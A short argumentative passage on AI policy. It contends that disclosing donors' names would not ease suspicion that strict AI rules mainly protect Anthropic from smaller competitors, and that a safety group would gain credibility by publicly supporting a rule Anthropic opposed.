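Publishing the donors' names would not reassure people who think strict rules would mainly protect Anthropic from smaller competitors. They are suspicious because they already know about Anthropic's money. A safety group would be more convincing if it publicly supported a rule that Anthropic opposed.
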